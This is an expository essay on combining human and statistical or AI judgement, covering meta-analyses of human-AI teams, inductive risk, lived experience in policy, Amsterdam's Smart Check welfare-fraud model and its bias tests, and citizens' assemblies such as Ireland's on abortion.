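In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinical prediction, where a professional uses their own judgement to weigh information about a person, with statistical prediction, where a fixed formula combines that information. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies and found that the formulas nearly always predicted at least as well as the professionals.

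Grove and colleagues' *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than professionals on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while professionals did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. The two were about equal in many studies, and a formula is usually cheaper and more consistent.

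Meehl acknowledged an exception that researchers still call the "broken leg" case. A formula may correctly predict each week that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but someone who knows he broke his leg on Thursday should ignore that week's prediction. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) treats such cases as uncommon, but as ones in which a person can correct an algorithm that is better overall. However, professionals who are allowed to override the formula can start to see exceptions in too many cases.

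### When a second estimate helps

Meehl's comparison leaves open whether a person and a machine together could do better than either alone. For numerical estimates, that depends on how large their errors are and how often they err in the same direction.

Suppose neither is biased, the machine's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the person's have a standard deviation of 1.5. The variances are then 1 and 2.25. Suppose also that the errors have a correlation of 0.2, so their covariance is 0.2 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.3. If the person's estimate gets weight w and the machine's gets 1 − w, the weighted average has an error variance of

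(1 − w)² × 1 + w² × 2.25 + 2w(1 − w) × 0.3

The variance is lowest, at about 0.82, when w = (1 − 0.3) / (1 + 2.25 − 0.6), or about 0.26. The machine alone has a variance of 1. So a clearly worse estimate can still improve a better one if it gets about a quarter of the weight.

In general, if the machine's error size is a, the person's is b and the correlation is ρ, the best weight for the person is

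w = (a² − ρab) / (a² + b² − 2ρab)

This is positive only when ρ is less than a/b. Here a/b is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and at that correlation the person's estimate adds nothing. The table shows the error variance for three ways of choosing the weights. The middle one uses the weights that would be best if the errors were independent, which give the person's estimate a weight of about 0.31.

| Correlation of errors | Best weights | Weights that assume independence | Equal weights |
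|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.31 |

A plain average is worse than the machine alone once the correlation passes 0.25. All of these figures are still far below 2.25, the variance for the person alone. The less accurate party always gains from sensible use of the more accurate one, but the more accurate party gains from the other only if their errors are different enough.

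In practice, officials don't know exactly how their own errors correlate with a machine's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) studies a person who must decide whether to use a machine's advice without this knowledge. If the errors are negatively correlated and the machine's signal rises with the truth, some reliance on the machine is certain to help. The more positively correlated the errors are, the better the machine and the noisier the person's judgement must be to guarantee a gain.

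Experts and models tend to err together when they use the same information. A doctor and a model that read the same blood test will both go wrong if the laboratory mixed up the samples. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when the doctor overlooks this overlap and treats the model's advice as independent confirmation, so that the test counts twice. With little overlap, the advice still helps. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak model leaves the doctor worse off than no advice, but a strong enough model makes up for the double counting. With high overlap, the best choice is always either the doctor alone or the model alone. A perfectly rational doctor would avoid these problems by discounting the repeated evidence.

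When an expert and a model draw on different evidence, combining them can produce a larger gain than either achieves alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a very rare disease that doctors treat only above a certain probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 patients has the disease, doctors treat when the probability reaches 25 percent, and a warning from either the doctor's examination or the model is 20 times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. One warning raises the probability to only about 2 percent, but two independent warnings raise it to about 29 percent, which is enough for the patient to be treated.

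### What experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, ran the largest test of whether people achieve such gains. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task, and found 106 in 74 papers, giving 370 comparisons.

On average, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, although there were signs that studies with this result were more likely to be published.

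The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments in the review found both patterns using the same interface and the same AI accuracy throughout. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems reviewed, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

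Results were worse than average for tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance. On average, neither explanations of the AI's advice nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference.

The comparison is stricter than the choice an agency usually faces, for two reasons. Its baseline is the better of two measured scores, and picking the higher score tends to overstate performance a little (the optimiser's curse). It also assumes that someone knows whether the person or the model is better, whereas an agency with a new model may not. According to the review, rare errors with very serious consequences can justify involving a person even if average accuracy falls.

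*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* offers a further reason for the poor average.

That reanalysis of all 74 papers found that most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right, so they had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. There was tentative evidence that experiments with this feedback had better results. Providing both explanations and feedback was associated with people and AI together outperforming either alone, while providing explanations without feedback was associated with losses. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

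The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled all tested systems older than those now in use. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises later trials with doctors, which had broadly similar results. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In their later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. Doctors did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but working together did not automatically produce better results than the AI alone.

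Trials take longer than model releases, and GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so even these results provide little direct evidence about the strongest current models. The split in Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggests that people will find it harder to add accuracy as models improve. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical cases and describe a "dominance trap", in which people become less willing to correct an algorithm that has a strong advantage over them. In Amin and colleagues' model, the machine alone eventually performs best if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it.

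### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and overrides

Automation bias leads people to accept bad advice from machines, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015, after experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it outperformed them.

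Campagner and colleagues classify every case by whether the person's first judgement, the machine's advice and the final decision were each right. The interesting cases are those where the person and the machine disagree.

| Person at first | Machine | Final decision | Tendency that favours this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appreciation of algorithms |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Attachment to one's first judgement |
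| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Automation bias |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Algorithm aversion |

Distrust leads people to discount good machine advice as well as bad, so training them simply to trust machines more, or less, replaces one kind of error with another.

Suppose a machine is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and an official in 700, with independent errors. Both are right in 560 cases, both are wrong in 60, only the machine is right in 240, and only the official is right in 140. If the official keeps the shared answer whenever they agree, the result depends on the 380 disagreements. Settling these by coin toss would give 750 correct decisions on average, more than the official alone but fewer than the machine. To beat the machine, the official has to pick the right side in more than 240 of the disagreements, or about 63 percent, which means correcting the machine's errors more often than overriding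 its correct answers.

Under selective override, an official follows the machine's prediction by default and departs from it only for a reason the machine could not have taken into account, such as a document that arrived after it produced the score. The agency can ask staff to record these reasons and later check which kinds led to better decisions. Asking for the official's own judgement before showing the score helps to keep the official's errors independent of the machine's. It also lets the agency measure automation bias by counting how often officials abandon a correct first answer. A legal duty of human oversight cannot secure these benefits if the overseer lacks the time or information to notice a mistake.

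Another approach is to give the expert and the machine different parts of the task. For example, a machine could search a medical file for possible drug interactions, and the doctor could talk with the patient. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that fixed the division of labour in advance. On average, the combination did better than either the human or the machine alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

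### How much evidence is enough

Experts make value judgements even when they decide what the facts are. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. It makes sense to demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

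Suppose a regulator thinks that leaving a toxic chemical on the market is nine times as bad as banning a harmless one. The regulator should then ban a chemical once the probability that it is toxic exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. A toxicologist who reports only that a chemical "is toxic" or "is not toxic" has already applied a threshold like this, perhaps without noticing.

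Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and let whoever has to act set the threshold. Cooke's model follows this advice by asking experts for ranges instead of verdicts, and an agency can require software that labels people "high risk" to report probabilities instead. Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability must still decide that the evidence for it is good enough.

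Heather Douglas strengthened his side of the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at decisions scientists make before they reach a final probability. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out. Experts can't refer every such decision to an elected official, but they can report how many slides were borderline and how the result changes if those slides are counted.

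Rules for combining human and machine judgements carry inductive risk too. Campagner and colleagues compare a rule that diagnoses a disease only if the doctor and the machine both find it with a rule that diagnoses it if either does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the doctor and the machine each detect 80 percent of ill patients and correctly clear 90 percent of healthy ones, with independent errors. The stricter rule misses 36 ill patients and gives 9 healthy ones a false diagnosis, for 45 errors. The looser rule misses 4 and gives 171 false diagnoses, for 175 errors. The stricter rule would look better in a study that counted errors, but a hospital that considers a missed case more than about five times as bad as a false diagnosis should choose the looser one.

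### When there is no right answer to score

Every result in this section depends on a reference answer that is treated as correct, and that answer may be less reliable than it looks. Medical studies sometimes take it from a consensus of experts. *AI Consilium*, for example, uses physicians' ratings as its reference for the quality of AI-written opinions. A system that noticed something the whole panel had missed would be rated lower for it. In welfare cases, a city that investigates only the files its model flags never learns how many errors the other files contain, so it cannot tell how good the model is at finding errors.

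Value judgements may have no right answer. Dalkey took up this problem in 1969 because organisations were already using Delphi to set goals, often by asking each member to divide 100 points among them. He proposed treating such judgements as estimates of something real if they passed three tests: individual answers are not arbitrary, they converge when members see the group's results, and similar groups reach similar conclusions. But a group whose members share a prejudice could pass all three. Two panels of surgeons might agree closely on who should receive a kidney, while two panels of dialysis patients agree just as closely on a different choice. Dalkey also noted some evidence that answers converge very little when people are saying how they personally feel about a question.

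An agency can still score predictions about the factual parts of such a decision. In allocating kidneys, it can check predictions of how long each patient would live with and without a transplant, and give more weight to the doctors or models that predict best. But it has no known answer against which to score judgements about whether a patient who would gain five years of life should come before one who has waited ten years. If it used the same weights for that question, the best forecasters of survival would have the most say over fairness, even though their record doesn't show that they judge fairness better than the patients do.

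## What lived experience adds, and how it is brought in

A dialysis patient can give two reasons for having a say in how a country allocates kidneys. The first is that she may know things about waiting and treatment that surgeons and statisticians do not. The second is that the allocation rule will affect her life, which gives her a right to be heard even if she has no new information to offer.

The two claims call for different procedures. An agency that wants knowledge should look for the people who know most, and it can stop asking when it stops learning. An agency that is honouring the right to be heard has to hear a fair range of the people affected, including those who repeat what others have said, and it has to answer them. That right remains even when evidence refutes the claim to knowledge in a particular case.

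### What the sheep farmers knew

The usual evidence that lived experience is a source of knowledge is the case of the Cumbrian sheep farmers, whom officials misadvised after Chernobyl. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed them for *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). Government scientists were testing whether bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, would keep caesium out of the grass. They spread different amounts on different plots and fenced sheep in each plot to compare the results. The farmers objected that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition in a pen, which would spoil the comparison. According to Wynne, the scientists later abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given, without acknowledging their criticism.

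The farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists at first told them it came from Chernobyl, but later measurements traced about half of it to older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were partly right, but they could not have shown this without laboratory measurements to tell old caesium from new. They were much better placed to judge how sheep would behave in a pen than where the caesium came from.

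The farmers' knowledge had little effect at the time. The government did not lift the last restrictions on sheep until 2012. Wynne's study shows that experts can miss things local people know, but it covers a single dispute in which the experts made obvious mistakes, so it cannot establish how often local people are right.

### How AIDS activists changed drug trials

American AIDS activists had far more influence. Steven Epstein, also a sociologist, described their campaign in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995). In the 1980s, many people with AIDS joined drug trials because it was the only way to get treatment, and a trial might give half of them a placebo. Some took their pills to a chemist to find out whether they contained the drug. Others pooled their pills so that everyone would get some of the drug, or secretly took other medicines. When the two groups in a trial share their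 pills, their treatment becomes similar, so comparing them shows little about the drug's effect. The activists knew this was happening and could explain why stricter rules would not stop it.

Activists also taught themselves virology and statistics, which let them put their objections in terms researchers had to answer. For example, they argued that a trial that excludes everyone on other medication gives a clean result, but about patients who are rare outside trials. Some biostatisticians already agreed. Researchers loosened entry rules and let participants take other drugs, and activists won seats on the committees of the main federal trials network. In 1989 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a treatment for AIDS-related pneumonia using data from trials run by community doctors.

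The activists' knowledge only partly explains this success. Researchers needed patients to enrol and follow the rules, so the activists could bargain. Many of them were also well educated and well connected, and they had an organised movement behind them. The farmers had useful knowledge too, but the scientists lost little by ignoring it.

### Epistemic injustice

People may also be disbelieved because of prejudice. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the title phrase for a wrong done to someone as a person who knows things. One form is testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who she is. A welfare investigator does this if he doubts a woman's account of her rent because he thinks claimants lie.

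Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because their group has had too little part in shaping shared concepts. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she claimed unemployment benefit, she had to say why she had left, and could only put down "personal reasons". Her claim failed. The women who took up her case had to find a name for what had happened to her, and settled on "sexual harassment".

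The two wrongs need different remedies. Training investigators, or checking whose statements they reject, might reduce testimonial injustice. Neither would have helped Wood, nor would a questionnaire that listed only the reasons officials already recognised. She needed to talk with other women who had been through the same thing. Her case is a reason for an agency to let affected people meet on their own before asking them to comment on its categories.

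Fricker's theory does not imply that affected people are right. A scientist who rejects a farmer's explanation because an isotope measurement contradicts it is not doing the farmer an injustice.

### Whose experience counts as expertise

If experience can amount to expertise, an agency needs some way to tell when it does. Harry Collins and Robert Evans tried to provide one in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They accepted that scientists had wrongly ignored people like the Cumbrian farmers, but worried that their fellow sociologists could no longer say where participation in technical decisions should stop. They proposed basing participation on what a person can do, and distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with those who do it.

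On this account, the farmers had contributory expertise in hill sheep but lacked certificates. Neither side had the interactional expertise to talk to the other well enough to combine what they knew. Epstein's activists acquired it through study. A shopper who eats lamb has neither kind of expertise, so she has no special place in the technical discussion, although as a citizen she has as much right as anyone to help decide what level of risk is acceptable. Similarly, a parent whose child shows the first signs of autism soon after a vaccination knows when the signs appeared, but she cannot tell from this whether the vaccine caused them, because some children would show signs in those weeks anyway.

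Wynne objected in a 2003 reply that Collins and Evans took for granted what a dispute is about. Someone has to decide that before anyone can say who is an expert on it, and officials usually do so without noticing. This seems right, but Collins and Evans's test is still useful once a person has made a factual claim, because it asks whether their experience could have taught them that. The test helps much less in deciding which questions to ask, which was the main disagreement between the city of Amsterdam and its welfare recipients.

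### Smart Check and the Participation Council

In autumn 2021, city employees presented Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for scoring welfare applications, to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van de Verordening op de Participatieraad* (2015), the municipal rules that created the council, reserved at least a third of the seats for recipients speaking for themselves and required the city executive to weigh the council's advice explicitly.

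The council met the project's staff three times. Guo and Geiger report that its feedback led the city to use fewer variables and to leave out those that might introduce bias, including age. But the members opposed the scheme itself, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. They called it disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, and then stopped taking part. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city continued it.

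The city first tested the model for bias in May 2022. It had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. For the test, it ran the model on recent applications and had investigators check those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

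Whether a model is biased depends on how bias is measured. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four measures of bias for the city's original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
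| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and worse for Dutch applicants on the third measure in the table. The city chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, the second measure, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That choice can leave blameless applicants in one group more likely to be flagged than those in the other. The figures imply that the data marked about 47 percent of Dutch and 60 percent of non-Dutch applications as worth investigating. Suppose a new model wrongly flagged 10 percent of each group. Those errors would fall on the 53 percent of Dutch applicants and the 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, so a blameless Dutch applicant would have a 19 percent chance of being flagged and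 a blameless non-Dutch applicant a 25 percent chance. As long as the underlying rates differ and the model wrongly flags some people, it cannot equalise both the share of each whole group wrongly flagged and the share of each group's blameless applicants flagged. The underlying rates were also doubtful, because they depended on investigators' judgements, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

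The city then reweighted the training data so that errors by applicants with non-Western nationalities counted for less and errors by those with Western nationalities for more. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, the city claimed that Smart Check judged applications better than staff did and treated people more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic. But the reweighting had widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. The city had not checked whether applicants had children, a check that people who had raised children on benefits would have been well placed to suggest.

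Elected members of the city council first heard of the project in March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin. In the pilot that summer, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The biases reversed, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. The model also sent more people for investigation than before, although it was meant to send fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold could have fixed the excess of flags, since more than half of the training cases were worth investigating but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. It found the reversal of the biases harder to explain.

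Project staff wanted about another year to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with so much bias. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told Guo and Geiger that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision, although people did not treat it as one.

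Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had opposed the pilot partly because of the risk of discrimination, and had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory too. The council was right on both points. This is only moderate evidence that lived experience gave its members special knowledge, because Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also warned of hidden biases, on technical grounds. The members' experience gave them a different view of the problem. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in a recipient's life, and officials' distrust, none of which a better model would have solved.

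Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may have been right about how the council would have responded, but fear of another scandal does not invalidate the argument in the March 2022 letter that the scheme was disproportionate.

### An experiment on losers' consent

The claim that people have a right to be heard doesn't depend on whether hearing them improves the decision. But hearing them may also affect how people respond to the result. Political scientists call the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recorded personal experiences could increase losers' consent.

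In the study, 181 American crowd-workers were asked to vote on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic workers. About half had earlier given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and views. Separately, about half of all participants saw a display of other participants, arranged by their support for the proposal, as predicted by a language model, and by the relevance of their experience. Those who saw the display had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high predicted support, where they could read excerpts and listen to recordings. Combining the interview and display conditions gave four groups of 42 to 48 people. Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them.

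Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations (90 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01) and understanding of the decision process by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Participants also reported changing their views somewhat, but their support for the policies barely changed. They were more willing to accept the outcome even though they still disagreed with it, as losers' consent requires.

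The interview made people feel 0.51 standard deviations more heard, but it also reduced the display's effect on trust by 0.53, to about 0.18 for people who had both. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had told their stories felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, an agency that collects personal testimony raises expectations that it then has to meet.

The experiment cannot show that the stories caused the gain in trust. The display also showed how support was distributed, and in follow-up interviews some participants said that seeing how others voted had persuaded them. Participants who saw the display listened to only about six minutes of audio on average. The comparison group saw little more than a result, so almost any explanation might have increased trust.

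The researchers had fixed every outcome in advance and selected the profiles to match, so trust rose even though the participants' votes made no difference. That is reasonable in an experiment, but it means the study measured perceived legitimacy. A city could use the same display to make people feel better about a decision they could not change.

### Failures and remedies

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein classed informing, consulting and placating people as tokenism because officials can listen and then do as they like. The Participation Council fits her description of placation, since it could advise on the model but not stop it. The top of her eight-rung ladder is full citizen control, which would be hard to defend here because other residents also pay for welfare and depend on it. A more modest remedy is to consult before anyone starts building, say which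 decisions are still open, and publish a reply to each objection. If the affected group rejects a project outright, the elected council could be required to vote on it. In Amsterdam, this rule would have brought Smart Check to politicians a year before they first heard of it.

Spokespeople may not resemble the people they speak for. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and those with the time and confidence to join a committee are unlikely to be typical. In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) said an evaluation had found that the council was not working properly, and did not mention Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor with 6 to 12 members appointed by the city executive. It must aim for a mix of backgrounds and districts and consult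 recipients outside the committee. Former members of either council cannot be reappointed, which brings in new people but excludes those who remember what happened before. The AIDS activists had the opposite problem, because they had less in common with other patients the longer they studied the science. In October 2025 Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) opened seats to former recipients and people with professional expertise, while aiming to keep at least six for current recipients or their organisations.

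A vivid story can also have more influence than it should. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and a chance to donate some of it to fight hunger. They donated an average of $2.38 after reading about one girl, $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of people, and $1.43 after reading both. Some participants in the losers' consent experiment were alert to this. One said that a "sob story" could not justify a broad policy, and another gave more weight to a nurse's account of staff shortages than to people who wanted a higher wage for themselves. A sensible rule is to use stories to find out how a harm happens and then collect data on how often it does. A single mother's account of a wrongful investigation, for example, is a good reason to check the error rate for parents.

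Taking part is work, but agencies often expect people to do it unpaid. Members of the Participation Council received only a capped allowance for expenses. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) argues that AI developers rely on a great deal of unpaid and unrecognised participation, which they should acknowledge as work and pay for. Paying welfare recipients takes some care, because the income may reduce their benefits. Members of Amsterdam's new committee still receive only expenses, but city staff now organise its meetings, explain policy questions and write up its advice as the members wish. This saves the members a lot of work, but it also means that city staff draft the committee's criticism of the city. Simulating participants with AI would save even more work, but the city would not hear from anyone affected.

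People with the same experience can still want opposite things. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by AIDS activists, urged the FDA not to rush approval of the drug saquinavir before a large trial had shown whether it helped patients live longer. Other activists were furious, because people close to death could not wait for the results (Epstein, *Impure Science*, 1996). Both sides knew the disease at first hand, but they disagreed about how much risk current patients should bear so that more could be learned about the drug. An agency facing such a disagreement should report both views, the reasons for them and roughly how many people hold each. If it asks "the patients" for one agreed statement, it may get a compromise that neither side wanted.

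## How structured public deliberation works

Patients can tell an agency what is at stake in a kidney allocation rule, but everyone else has a stake too, because they pay for the service and may need it one day. An opinion poll would reach them, but most people have not thought much about kidney allocation. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) attribute this to a weak incentive to study the subject, since one opinion among millions makes almost no difference.

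A mini-public, a deliberating group chosen by lot to resemble a population, changes that incentive. Members have a better reason to do the reading when each person's opinion is one of a dozen around a table. The lottery, called sortition, usually uses quotas for age, sex, education and similar traits.

### Four kinds of mini-public

| Type | Members | Length | Output | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
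| Citizens' jury | About 12 to 24 | 2 to 5 days | Joint recommendations, by consensus if possible | One specific question, often local |
| Consensus conference | About 14 | Two preparatory weekends, then 3 or 4 days | A written statement | A new technology |
| Deliberative Poll | Several hundred | Usually a weekend | Each member's private answers, before and after | Informed opinion on many proposals |
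| Citizens' assembly | About 100 to 160 | Several weekends over some months | Recommendations, usually by vote | Constitutional or national policy |

The Deliberative Poll differs most from the others because its participants never have to agree on anything. They fill in the same confidential questionnaire at the start and the end, so researchers can measure how opinions change. Members of an assembly have to negotiate a text, which officials can act on, but it is harder to tell what each member privately thinks.

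Governments use these bodies more than they once did. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 cases in 28 OECD countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected members. The yearly number peaked at 62 in 2021. Of the 148 cases from 2021 to 2023, 41 percent dealt with the environment and 70 percent were local or regional. The OECD's count is probably too low. According to *2025 review* (2026), a German report counted 76 new or completed mini-publics in Germany alone in 2022 and 58 in 2025. The two counts must use different definitions, or the OECD must miss many cases.

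### The Irish assembly on abortion

The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, set up a citizens' assembly in 2016 with 99 citizens and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. The first of several subjects in its remit was the Eighth Amendment. This clause of the constitution gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and so ruled out almost all abortions. Irish parties had taken up the idea of citizens' assemblies before the 2011 election, when they wanted to win back voters' trust after the 2008 recession (Saintraint and Suiter, 2024). An earlier convention, in which politicians sat with citizens, had led to the 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage.

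Recruitment was the weakest step. A polling company went door to door until it had signed up 99 people. In UCD's *Citizens' Assemblies*, the political scientist David Farrell says that people recruited by cold calling are more likely to drop out, and that perhaps only 70 percent of members attended some Irish meetings. The method was also open to abuse. The Citizens' Assembly's *Final Report on Manner in which Referenda are Held Fixed Term Parliaments* (2023) has a chapter on the recruitment of seven replacement members for the January 2018 meeting through a recruiter's personal contacts. The assembly had finished its work on abortion before that meeting.

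The members spent four weekends hearing evidence and discussing it. An expert advisory group helped to plan the programme, and the speakers included lawyers, doctors, ethicists and campaigners from both sides. The Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion* reports that women also described how the abortion laws had affected them, and that Laffoy thanked them at the end. Between talks, members sat at small tables and discussed what they had heard. Each table had a facilitator, whose job was to keep the group on the subject and draw in quiet members without offering an opinion.

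In April 2017 the members met for a fifth weekend to agree on the issues for the ballot, settle its exact wording, and then vote (Citizens' Assembly, *Fifth Meeting of the Citizens’ Assembly on the Eighth Amendment*, 2017). The draft ballot paper (Citizens' Assembly, 2023) shows how one vote led to the next. Ballot 1 asked whether the constitution should keep the clause in full. If a majority had said yes, the voting would have ended there.

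In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 87 percent of members voted against keeping the constitution's clause on abortion in full. In the next ballot, 56 percent voted to replace or amend the clause rather than delete it, according to 98FM's *Citizen's Assembly Publishes Final Abortion Report*. Members then voted 51 to 38 for a new provision that would explicitly let parliament legislate on abortion. They had amended the ballot paper themselves before that vote, according to The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*. In a later ballot, 64 percent supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy.

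The assembly's report went to a parliamentary committee, which had three months from its first meeting to report its conclusions to both houses. In a referendum in May 2018, 66.4 percent of voters chose to remove the clause and let parliament legislate, much as the assembly had proposed.

Farrell, Suiter and Harris (2018), in *‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation*, describe the role of the two Irish mini-publics in the referendums as significant. The assembly plausibly influenced the agenda, since it proposed a more permissive abortion law than many politicians had expected. Its effect on voters is much less clear, because Irish opinion on abortion had been changing for years and we cannot observe how the country would have voted without an assembly. The 64 percent vote in the assembly was close to the 66.4 percent in the referendum, which suggests that the members' views were not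 far from the electorate's, although the two votes asked different questions.

### Who gets a seat

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes how panels are usually selected. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, then draw the panel from those who volunteer, typically 2 to 5 percent of those invited. Graduates are more likely to volunteer than other people, so a simple draw from the volunteers would give them too many seats.

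Suppose half of a city's adults are graduates, and the city wants a panel of ten. It invites 2,000 graduates and 2,000 non-graduates, of whom 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer. A simple draw would give every volunteer a 10 percent chance and fill eight seats with graduates on average. If the city instead reserves five seats for each group, the panel matches the population, but a graduate volunteer has a 6.25 percent chance (5/80) and a non-graduate volunteer has a 25 percent chance (5/20). The selection is still fair when counted from the invitation, because each group gets five seats for 2,000 people invited.

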